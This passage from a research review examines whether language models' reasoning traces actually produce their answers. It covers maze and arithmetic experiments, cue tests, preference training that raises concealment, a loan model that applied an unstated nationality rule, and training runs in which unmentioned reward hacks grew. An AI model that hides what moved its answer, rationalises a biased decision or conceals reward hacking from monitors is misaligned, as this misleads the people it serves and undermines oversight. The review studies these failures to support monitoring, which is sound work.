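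More surprisingly, the swapped models gave the right path for their maze at least as often as the models with correct traces, even though they wrote logs of searches through a different maze. A second training run with random walls gave the same ordering.

### How can a trace from the wrong maze help?

In the swapped data, the trace is statistically independent of both the maze and the path, so the best prediction of the path ignores the trace. Training on this data pushes the model directly toward complete bypass, whereas occasional errors in the steps only encourage it.

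The content of these traces can't explain why the swapped Wilson model did so much better than the one trained without traces. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation before it answers. Learning to predict search logs may also teach it which cells are neighbours, which would help it find paths. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and logs written in plain English. They regard the results as largely consistent with the first experiment, but the main effect disappeared, because the swapped, unrelated traces no longer helped. On Wilson mazes, the model found 99.7% of paths after training without traces, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On mazes with longer corridors, which were harder, the figures were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%, so correct traces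 helped a good deal there. In both tests, whenever the model trained on correct traces found a right path, its trace was also valid.

Two of the same researchers later joined a team that tested swapped traces on school mathematics. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a set of synthetic word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. For some models, they randomly shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

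| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| first 10% of sentences jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| first 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| none | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Here the swapped traces were slightly worse than no trace. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, which suggests that it could do those directly. On the longest problems it barely beat the accuracy of always answering 0, which is about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of the problem, while longer word problems need more calculations in sequence than the network can do without writing anything down. The swapped mazes therefore show that a model can do well with an irrelevant trace on a task it can learn to solve without one,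 but not that a trace's content is unimportant when the model needs the trace.

### What GRPO does to the steps

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the maze models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the same kind, rewarding only the path. The Wilson model that had learned from correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its right paths with a valid trace stayed near 98%. With random walls, validity collapsed:

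| GRPO checkpoint | Right paths | Valid traces among right paths | Right path and valid trace, share of all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

The last column, the product of the two before it, shows how often the model solved a maze with a valid search. That rate rose up to checkpoint 70, and validity among right paths fell only because most of the newly solved mazes came with invalid traces. After checkpoint 70, the model solved fewer mazes with a valid search, even though the number of right paths kept rising.

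The theorem of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, predicts the first part. Correct traces should become more common as long as they lead to the right answer more often than incorrect ones do. Assuming every valid search led to a right path, invalid searches did so in about 20% of cases before GRPO, 62% at checkpoint 70 and 82% at the end. Valid searches still had an advantage at the end, though a smaller one, so the theorem doesn't predict that they would become rarer. However, these rates come from new mazes, and the theorem covers only the training questions.

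Across five kinds of test maze, traces that could not be parsed fell from 31% to 22% of responses, while traces that closed a cell missing from the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Leaving out a "create" entry is enough to cause the second error. GRPO may have favoured searches that skipped some of the bookkeeping but reached an answer more reliably, though nobody has tested this.

The Wilson model may have avoided this because GRPO can reinforce only what a model already writes, and few of its correct paths had invalid traces to begin with. Before GRPO, the share was about 3%, compared with 19% for the other model. But each starting model had only one GRPO run, so chance could explain some of the difference.

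The reward did not require valid searches. With the same training, the swapped models rose to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and 98.5% on mazes with random walls, but they still never wrote a valid trace.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), by contrast, studied natural-language traces on GSM8K, using another language model to look for errors. It found that outcome reinforcement made the steps more coherent, especially on problems that the model newly got right. Coherence is weaker than validity, because steps can be consistent with one another and still fail to solve the problem. Still, the gain suggests that rewarding answers does not usually cause the collapse seen in the random-wall mazes. Direct comparisons of rewards remain scarce, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that recent studies almost exclusively reward the final answer.

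### Starting from corrupt worked solutions

Outcome reinforcement might repair bad steps that a model has learned by imitation. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested how well the answers recover. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and planted six types of error in the worked solutions of GSM8K. The errors, such as dividing instead of multiplying or forgetting a step, were modelled on mistakes from an earlier GRPO run. They put each error in either the first or the last equation, and a program carried it through the rest of the solution.

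They also varied whether the steps, the answer, or both were wrong. With ten levels of corruption and one clean set, this made 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 versions of SFT. The score is the share of test problems that a model gets right in at least one of two attempts.

After SFT alone, models averaged 43.61% if trained on clean solutions and 13.80% if every solution was corrupt. GRPO on the original problems then raised the models to about 60% regardless of their SFT data. The worst of them ended 1.83 points below the model that started from clean solutions. GRPO without SFT reached 35.00%, partly because the model had never learned the expected format.

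Very little SFT was enough to prevent that. After SFT on eight three-line examples of wrong addition, GRPO reached 69.30%, compared with 60.71% after clean SFT on the full dataset. With eight examples of correct addition, it reached only 60.93%. There is no obvious reason why training on wrong sums would help more than training on correct ones, so some of these differences are probably luck.

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model the form of reasoning and that reinforcement independently finds its function, but their evidence is about answers. They did not check the steps after GRPO or test whether the answers depended on them. In a third of the corrupt versions, wrong steps led to a right answer, and such data can teach a model to ignore its steps. GRPO could have raised accuracy by correcting the steps or by improving answers that did not depend on them. The 361 models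 would be excellent for testing which happened, since they reached nearly the same accuracy from very different training data.

The closest available measurement comes from Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 mazes in which some of the traces were swapped, then applied GRPO:

| Share of traces swapped | Right paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among right paths, before → after GRPO |
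|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| half | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
| three quarters | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

All three models recovered their accuracy, but only the first also wrote valid traces more often. The model with the worst training data ended with the most correct paths and the fewest valid traces. GRPO seems to have reinforced whatever already worked for each model. A small model probably relies on its steps more for word problems than these models did for mazes, so GRPO may have corrected more of OLMo's steps.

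### An invalid trace can still produce the answer

These experiments measure whether a trace is valid, not whether the answer depends on it, so a model that gives a right answer after a wrong trace may still have used the trace. The errors that Puduppully and colleagues catalogued show how this can happen.

Their model trained on correct traces solved 2,376 of 4,096 problems with 23 operations, well beyond its training range. In 750 of those cases, or 31.6%, the trace was invalid. About half of the invalid traces failed because a step used the wrong quantity, and these are the reasons that the answer was still right:

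| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity, or the result of the step, had the right value anyway | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected the answer, which matched by coincidence | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In all of these cases, a model that followed its own numbers would have reached the right answer, so there is no sign of bypass. The errors are harmless because the table includes only problems the model answered correctly, and harmful errors usually led to wrong answers. Most of the other invalid traces could not be parsed, so they provide less evidence.

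At 15 operations, the model trained with 30% of its sentences jumbled scored about three times as high as the model with no trace. The checker found none of its traces valid, but writing them evidently helped it answer. The jumbled text still contained the names and values from the missing sentences, so tokens can carry information to the answer even when the sentences around them have lost their ordinary meaning. However, these traces were less meaningless than the checker's verdict suggests, because most of their sentences were intact.

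### Do the tokens mean what they say?

Kambhampati and colleagues, whose group ran the maze experiments, take them as evidence against reading traces as reasoning at all. They propose to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, some added text PA may raise the chance of a correct solution:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

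This inequality can hold even if PA makes no sense to a person. Strings of apparent gibberish can override a model's safety training, so text can strongly affect a model without having any ordinary meaning. On this view, traces are readable because they resemble the human writing in the training data, and that resemblance may fade as developers rely more on outcome reinforcement. Kambhampati and colleagues don't rule out meaningful traces, but they advise verifying the answer rather than trusting it because the trace looks sensible. In one of their group's studies, showing people a trace made them more likely to accept an answer, even when it was wrong.

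They also have evidence from pretrained models. In a question-answering task, models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with right answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct traces. In another comparison, training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the student model the highest accuracy, though people found those traces the hardest to follow. The first result has the same weakness as the swapped mazes, because a model that can answer directly may do well by ignoring bad steps. The second concerns how easily people can read the traces, not whether the traces are true.

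The main reply is that a network trained from scratch on search logs has never learned a language. For such a model, "close" is one of 944 arbitrary symbols and gets its meaning only from the logs. A pretrained model was trained on a huge body of human text that uses the same words consistently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calls the result a natural language prior and argues that it keeps the text between question and answer understandable to people. Strictly, this argument covers only the information in the text, but the paper extends it to the method that produced the text because language models also imitate written human reasoning.

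A second part of the reply concerns task difficulty. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that on sufficiently hard tasks a model must use legible text as its working memory. On this view, many reports of unfaithfulness come from tasks on which the model didn't need a trace. The iGSM results support the claim that models need a trace on hard tasks, since unrelated traces failed once the problems were long enough. They don't show that the trace must be legible, because the model with jumbled sentences also needed its trace, and part of that trace was unreadable. Legibility has to come from the language prior, and outcome reinforcement has no term that protects it.

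In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a position between the two camps. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. A scratchpad can be informative even if it is incomplete or some of its lines are wrong.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests directly whether a pretrained model uses the content of its trace. It gave two versions of the same model, one after SFT and one after all post-training, the traces that both had written. Traces from the fully trained version led to better answers than those from the SFT version, whichever version received them. Incorrect traces had an even stronger effect, and the study concludes that natural reasoning clearly affects the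 output. The two versions responded to the same trace in much the same way. In the factorisation given at the start, later training seems to have improved p(t | q), the traces that the model writes, and left p(y | q, t), its use of them, largely unchanged. The experiment could have missed a small difference in use, but the effect of the traces' content shows that the model did not treat them as arbitrary filler.

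## Which training stage makes models leave out what moved the answer?

A trace can be valid, and can even produce the answer, while leaving out something that influenced it. Cue tests measure such omissions by planting an influence and counting how many traces describe it when it changes the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran these tests on three reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces, and seven ordinary chat models, which were prompted to write out steps. When adding a Stanford professor's opinion to the question changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, did so 7% of the time.

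The rates varied widely from cue to cue. These are the percentages of changed answers whose trace described the cue's influence:

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| Black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
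| User asks "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

Even a perfectly candid model would score below 100% on this measure. Models changed 1% to 5% of their answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, and the cues typically changed only 10% to 30%, so a few of the changes counted as the cue's effect were not caused by it. The reasoning models' traces were also two to five times as long, and a longer trace may mention a cue just because it mentions more things. Chua and Evans therefore also counted how often a trace described a cue as an influence when it had made no difference. The reasoning models still did better on most cues. Telling the chat models to include all relevant factors did not significantly help.

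R1 and V3 share their pre-training, so the difference in how often they mention cues must come from later stages. R1 went through alternating stages of imitation and reinforcement, while V3 had its own training as a chat model. The comparison therefore can't show whether R1 learned to mention cues or V3 learned not to.

### What a rater sees

Chua and Evans suspect preference training, which most chat models go through. People, or a model standing in for them, compare or score whole responses, and training favours the ones they like. The rater doesn't know that a cue changed the answer, so a trace that argues smoothly for the option a professor suggested looks more competent than one that argues for another option and then defers to the professor, which looks confused.

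To test this, they sampled each reasoning model repeatedly until they had pairs of responses with the same answer, one that acknowledged the cue's influence and one that didn't mention it. GPT-4o then scored each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that didn't mention the cue's influence scored higher in between 63% (Gemini) and 71% (Qwen) of pairs. An outcome reward would have been the same for both responses because their answers were the same.

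GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that developers use. Some of the cues also came with an instruction not to be biased by them, so GPT-4o may have marked down responses that admitted a cue's influence because they had broken that instruction. But it also preferred responses that didn't mention the cue in the professor and black-square cases, which had no such instruction.

Response length also matters. Among the pairs where the shorter response won, Chua and Evans found that the winner did not mention what had moved the answer in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Penalising long responses during outcome reinforcement could therefore discourage models from admitting what moved their answers, even without a rater.

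Hiding the trace from the rater may not be enough to protect it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights usually produce both the trace and the final response, so training the response to look good can also put some pressure on the trace.

### One model after each stage

Tests on a finished model can't distinguish between these explanations, but OLMo-3, an open model, has a published checkpoint from each stage of its training. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot reported a cue test on four of these checkpoints, taken after pre-training, SFT, preference training and RLVR.

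The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each training example has a question q, a preferred response w and a rejected response l, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(w \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w \mid q)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(l \mid q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(l \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the responses include traces, training reinforces any habit more common in the preferred traces than in the rejected ones, whether or not it was why they were preferred.

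Dhoot used 100 MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. Dhoot then added a hint to each prompt, in the form of a metadata block containing a wrong answer, and had each checkpoint answer every question 20 times. Gemini-3-Flash judged whether each trace hid the hint's influence. Concealment is the share of hint-following answers whose traces hid that influence.

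| Checkpoint | Follows the wrong hint | Concealment among followers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | about 1 in 10 | highest, but mostly an artefact |
| After SFT | nearly twice as often | 0.43, the lowest |
| After DPO | somewhat less often | above 0.5 |
| After RLVR | least often | about the same as after DPO |

The pre-trained model's score is weak evidence of how candid it is. In 85% of the concealing responses Dhoot inspected, the model rambled for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, without engaging with the metadata. In others it gave the answer before any reasoning, or wrote no reasoning.

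After SFT, the metadata easily swayed the model, but the traces often showed this influence. In the most common pattern (49%), the model worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata didn't match it, and switched to the planted option. After DPO, the traces no longer mentioned the mismatch. The model silently changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step to make the calculation reach the planted option (42%), or reinterpreted the question until that option was right (63%). These percentages overlap because one trace can do both.

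So concealment rose with preference training, and RLVR neither caused the rise nor reversed it. This result agrees with Chua and Evans's account and is the most direct evidence on the question, because everything before the DPO stage was the same.

It is less clear how much of the rise is a change in candour. Suppose the model followed the hint in 360 of its 2,000 answers after SFT. With concealment at 0.43, about 155 of those were silent and 205 open. If DPO had taught the model to resist the hint in 50 of the open cases, there would be 155 of each, and concealment would have reached 0.5 without any trace becoming less candid. This is plausible because a model that has already worked out the right answer and noticed the mismatch needs little further training to stick with it. The model's new habit of distorting its calculations suggests that the traces changed too, but the rates alone are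 not enough to establish this.

The concealment rate can rise while the total amount of concealed influence falls. When the final model followed the hint, it was less likely to admit it than the model after SFT, but it followed the hint much less often. By Dhoot's rough figures, silent use of the hint therefore fell from about 8% of all answers after SFT to perhaps 5% after RLVR.

Dhoot also had each checkpoint answer without writing a trace. Writing a trace lowered the measure of unfaithful behaviour by 0.11 after SFT and by 0.13 after RLVR. After DPO it made no significant difference (+0.02), which Dhoot attributes to the model using its trace to justify the hint. RLVR seems to have restored the trace's usefulness for resisting hints without restoring the model's openness about the hints it followed.

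These results cover one family of models and one kind of hint. A smaller run on GPQA, with 60 questions and 10 answers each, showed the same trend with more noise. The judge is another weakness, since Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge missed most of the traces that admitted a cue. After RLVR, OLMo-3 tended to cite the success rate listed in the metadata instead of the answer beside it, and a judge could reasonably count that as admitting the hint or not.

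### Outcome reinforcement mostly keeps the habits it finds

An outcome reward does not directly score whether a trace mentions a cue, but traces that mention one may still receive more reward. Chua and Evans suggest that models reason better about evidence they have written down. A model that writes "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" can then weigh the professor's expertise against its own arguments. If that leads to more right answers, training will make mentions more common.

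As with useful steps, the gain should fade once the model answers most training questions correctly, and experiments roughly show this. Chen and colleagues, in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), tracked verbalisation during outcome reinforcement. According to the summary in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off well before it was complete, so more reinforcement of the same kind would not make it complete. Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability scores rose mainly early in training. They report that allowing longer outputs during training may reduce the gain even when it improves performance, which is evidence against the idea that longer traces are automatically more open.

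*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, examined what happens when a model has to learn a new influence during reinforcement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played a loan officer. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses, and the model had to write its reasoning and then approve or reject. In the main experiment, the "correct" decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. GRPO rewarded that decision and the right format, regardless of what the reasoning said.

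The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, nearly always in a recap of the application.

The reasons the model did give changed to suit its decision. Two applications described the same 65-year-old administrator, whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, and differed only in nationality. The model called the deficit a minor concern when he was Canadian, but cited a relatively high risk of default and his approaching retirement when he was American.

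The model's decisions depended on these traces. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. Nationality acted mainly through p(t | q), by changing which reasons the model wrote, and the decision then followed from those reasons. The model would therefore have scored well on a test of causal dependence.

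A reader of the study objected that this may be only weak dependence. The model could have decided based on the nationality, written an excuse, and then read the decision back from the excuse because that was easier than finding one word in the prompt. The researcher who ran the experiments agreed, and tried letting the model add to its reasoning after the switch. The share of unchanged decisions fell to 75%, so the model sometimes used the added reasoning to return to the biased decision, but usually did not. Either way, a loan applicant who read the trace would have learned nothing about the real rule.

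There are two possible explanations for why the reward didn't lead the model to state the rule. First, a model can map "Canadian" to "approve" without intermediate steps, so stating the rule would hardly have helped. Second, GRPO can't reinforce a statement that the model never samples. The study's other experiments, which tied the decision to gender, age, education, occupation or net income, give some support to the second explanation. If responses that cited the relevant attribute were right more often before training than responses that didn't, citing it tended to become more common during training, and if they were right less often, it tended to become rarer. Those changes were small compared with the change in the decisions.

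Net income is an apparent exception because it often appeared in the traces, but a reader would have to compare several traces to see that one model was applying it backwards. That model, which had learned to approve applicants with a deficit, described a surplus of $90 as too thin to support a loan and a deficit of $940 as insignificant. Each trace included the factor that decided the case, so the judge counted it.

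The model's tendency not to mention nationality may have begun before reinforcement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model that had already been through alignment training, which may discourage a model from openly citing nationality in a loan decision. The study didn't repeat the experiment on a base model, which would be the obvious way to test this.

### When the reward depends on the trace

Outcome reinforcement leaves the trace's candour unchanged only if the reward ignores the trace. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a rare measurement of what happens when it doesn't, from Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward put pressure on the trace. It counted reward hacks, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The share of hacks that went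 unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% over the same period, so if they track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run after Google had removed the trace from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This contrast suggests that pressure on the trace, rather than reinforcement in general, probably taught the model not to mention hacking.

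The effect of grading reasoning traces probably depends on how much of it is done. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces during the reinforcement learning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough grading of this kind would make traces less monitorable, and it aims to avoid the practice.

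### Imitation passes on the omissions

SFT has no rater and no reward, but it can teach a model to omit a cue just as well, because the student copies what its teacher wrote and has no access to what influenced the teacher's answer. A student that perfectly matched its teacher's distribution over text would mention a cue exactly as often as the teacher. If R1 were the teacher and the professor were the cue, 41% of the traces behind changed answers would leave out the professor, and teacher forcing would train the student to reproduce those as much as the other 59%.

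When a teacher silently relies on a cue, discarding wrong answers removes its trace only if the cue is wrong. A teacher that silently relies on a leaked answer key, as in the arithmetic example at the start, gets the right answer, so its trace stays in the training data.

A developer could unintentionally make this problem worse. Suppose the teacher fails on hard problems, so the developer shows it the correct answers, asks for solutions that reach them, and trains the student on those solutions with the answers removed from the prompt. Each solution looks like a derivation, but the teacher wrote it already knowing the answer. The student can't learn to admit the answer's influence, because the answer isn't in its prompt.

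Whichever teacher is used, a trace that fully describes the teacher's reasons may still give a false account of the student's. If the teacher needed the written steps but the student simply recalls the answer, steps that accurately described the teacher's reasoning are misleading when the student writes them.

Imitation can also teach a model to disclose what influenced its answer. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's traces, without reinforcement, and Chua and Evans found that it described the professor's influence 48% of the time, compared with 59% for R1 and almost never for the ordinary chat version. With the black squares, the rates were 9% for the student and 25% for R1. Smaller students tended to disclose less. Few of the 800,000 training examples probably contained anything like a planted cue, so the students had to learn a general habit of commenting on the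 prompt, which carried over better to an obvious cue than to a subtle one. OLMo-3's openness after SFT could have the same origin if the traces it was trained on came from models with that habit.

### What pre-training contributes

A model can omit a cue from its trace without hurting its performance only if it can use the cue without writing about it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, attributes that ability mainly to pre-training. The study measured two abilities that make a trace less informative to an observer: reasoning without a trace and controlling what the trace contains. Lower perplexity in the base model and some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace.

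Perplexity is the exponential of the teacher-forcing loss per token, so the first result means models that predict text better after pre-training also need their traces less. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated.

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and neither counts omissions. A model that can leave the professor out of its trace on request may never do so unprompted. The findings on reinforcement are also less settled than those on pre-training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, from March 2026, found that models had less control over their traces after more reinforcement. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured monitorability directly in late 2025 and found that reinforcement at the scale then used had not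 materially reduced it. The newer study covers more capable models, and based on it OpenAI expects traces to reveal less as models improve.

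## Can the two regimes be combined so that the steps keep their role?

Outcome reinforcement can strengthen only the traces that a model already writes, while imitation can supply traces that it doesn't. One obvious combination is to fine-tune on worked traces first and reinforce afterwards. Yu and colleagues measured what this does to the link between steps and answers. They took eight puzzle tasks on which RLVR alone had left CIR and SR close to zero, such as rotating a matrix or filling in a small Sudoku grid. (CIR measures how much cutting the trace short changes the probability of the answer. SR measures whether a second model gets the same answer from the trace with and without the question.)

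OpenAI's o3-mini, instructed to show every computation as if teaching a student, wrote the worked traces. Qwen2.5-3B was then trained with SFT on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them, followed by GRPO.

| Worked traces before GRPO | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

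Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without SFT, but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also ended with higher CIR and SR after SFT on 8 or 64 traces. Chance doesn't explain why more traces generally led to higher scores, although a second run might have scored a little higher by chance because Yu and colleagues chose the eight tasks for their low scores.

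### Why reinforcement strengthened the link

Yu and colleagues applied SFT to the traces but not the answers, because they wanted to teach the model a way of working rather than the task itself. In the factorisation from the start of this report, their SFT had targets only for p(t | q), the steps the model writes. If the answers had been targets too, the model could have matched them equally well by using the steps or by using the question, and that ambiguity makes bypass possible. Leaving the answers out avoids training the model directly on that choice. The separation is imperfect because a complete worked trace usually ends by stating the result. The study also had no comparison run with the answers left in, so we can't tell from it how much the omission mattered.

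After SFT, there were useful traces to reinforce. In the earlier example, a model is right 90% of the time after a useful trace and 30% after an idle one. If one trace in a hundred is useful, 97% of the right answers follow idle traces, so nearly all the reinforcement of right answers makes the model better at answering without its steps. If half the traces are useful, only 25% of the right answers follow idle ones. Worked examples should therefore help most if they come before the model has learned to answer without its steps.

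The gain in accuracy supports this account. The model did much better once it had learned to write the work out, so written work can help on these tasks. A copy of the model that answered directly had earlier done slightly better on similar tasks, at least partly because the model couldn't yet produce useful steps by itself.

CIR may still overstate the improvement. Suppose a matrix problem has four operations and the researchers cut the trace after two. The model may report the matrix it has at that point, even if it could have worked out the final answer from the question. A better check would be to put a wrong number in one step and see whether the answer changes to match.

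### Fine-tuning data can also teach the shortcut

Misra and colleagues found that reinforcement could bring accuracy to about the same level after SFT on very different data, but they did not test the steps. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) did look at the traces in their chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess positions and then applied outcome reinforcement, during which the model wrote a trace before each answer.

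One fine-tuning dataset consisted mainly of chess positions paired with the best move, with no steps in between. Another gave the best line of play, four to six moves alternating between the two sides, followed by the resulting change in a chess program's evaluation. Both also included smaller amounts of other material, such as worked traces from another model. A third run used the first dataset and then the second.

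A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the traces from 1 to 10 on how effective the reasoning was, how efficient it was, and how well it matched the chosen move. The table gives the average of the three scores. Move rank runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best.

| Main fine-tuning data | Trace score, before → after reinforcement | Legal moves among those the trace mentions | Move rank after reinforcement |
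|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 5.0 → 2.2 | 48% → 83% | 0.82 |
| Best lines | 4.9 → 5.1 | 48% → 88% | 0.75 |
| Best moves, then best lines | 5.1 → 4.8 | 47% → 90% | 0.83 |

The model trained on best moves played well, but its traces often had little to do with its moves. In one trace, it discusses moving its king to f2 and making more use of its rooks, then answers b2b3, a move it never mentioned. Reinforcement increased the share of mentioned moves that were legal by a wide margin, even as the traces and answers diverged.

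This is probably because training on positions paired only with moves teaches the model to answer directly from the question. Reinforcement then rewards good moves whatever the trace contains. Dionisopoulos and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may be rationalising a move it has already chosen.

The benefit of the best lines is harder to explain. Each line gives the move to be played before the replies that justify it, so these data also train the model to answer immediately. Dionisopoulos and colleagues propose that predicting replies and evaluations teaches the model how a game develops, and that it can then use this knowledge in its reasoning. The third run fits this idea, because that model's trace score hardly fell even though it had also learned to name the best move directly.

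Results were less encouraging in smaller runs, which used a quarter of the fine-tuning data and half the reinforcement questions. The trace score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 with best lines and to 2.4 with best moves. It fell less, from 4.4 to 3.9, with fine-tuning on another model's worked traces for all four chess tasks, although that model played worse. The protection from best lines therefore seems to depend on the amount of training, but each large run was done only once.

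The judge's scores are also imprecise. Its ratings of how well the trace matched the move correlated at 0.68 with one researcher's ratings and at 0.43 with another's. As with the image questions described earlier, a match doesn't show that the answer came from the steps.

### Rewarding the trace

A developer without worked traces can reward the model for writing steps that matter. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures to the usual reward for a right answer:

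$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

The weights α and β set how much the trace counts, and setting both to 1 worked best. Estimating CIR from ten points along each trace, instead of at every token, saved computation. Training with SR used GPT-4o-mini to read each trace, with four attempts per question instead of eight.

Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally raised the other measure too. Final accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone. In three further runs with the CIR reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first but ended close to the original level. On tasks where the model started with almost no right answers, the added rewards didn't reliably help it find right answers, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve the task.

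A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. But SR−, the stricter score that discounts such copying, rose too, so copying can't account for the whole gain.

Another approach rewards or penalises individual sentences. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given passage. When an answer was right, each sentence of the trace received +1 if a separate model judged it consistent with the passage and −1 if not. During sampling, the program also cut a trace at its first unsupported sentence and had the model continue from just before it. GRPO could then compare two attempts with the same beginning, one with the unsupported sentence and one without.

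Before training with the method, the passage supported 67.4% of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's answers to questions about news stories, but only 6% of the traces were free of unsupported sentences. Across five sets of questions, the method raised the share of supported answers from 66.2% to 79.8%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary GRPO. Answer accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer (F1), rose from 44.9 to 62.3 with the method but fell to 38.7 with ordinary GRPO.

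These rewards depend on validity, and they don't prevent bypass because a sentence can agree with the passage without affecting the answer. A model could also earn +1 repeatedly by restating the passage. Nie and colleagues include a penalty based on information gain to discourage reward hacking.

### Training the answer to follow the steps

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, reduced the ambiguity of correct worked solutions by adding examples in which the steps and the question lead to different answers. Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write steps, with training that favours correct ones over altered or irrelevant ones. The second reads the question and the steps and gives the answer. Its loss includes the terms

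$$-\log p(y \mid q, t) \; - \; \log p(y' \mid q, t')$$

where t is a correct trace with the right answer y, and t′ is an altered trace with the different answer y′ that it supports. In the arithmetic problem from the first section, t′ might begin with 3 + 4 = 9, and y′ would then be 39. A model that ignored the steps would give the same answer to both examples and get one of them wrong. A further term lowers the score of the right answer after altered steps relative to its score after correct ones.

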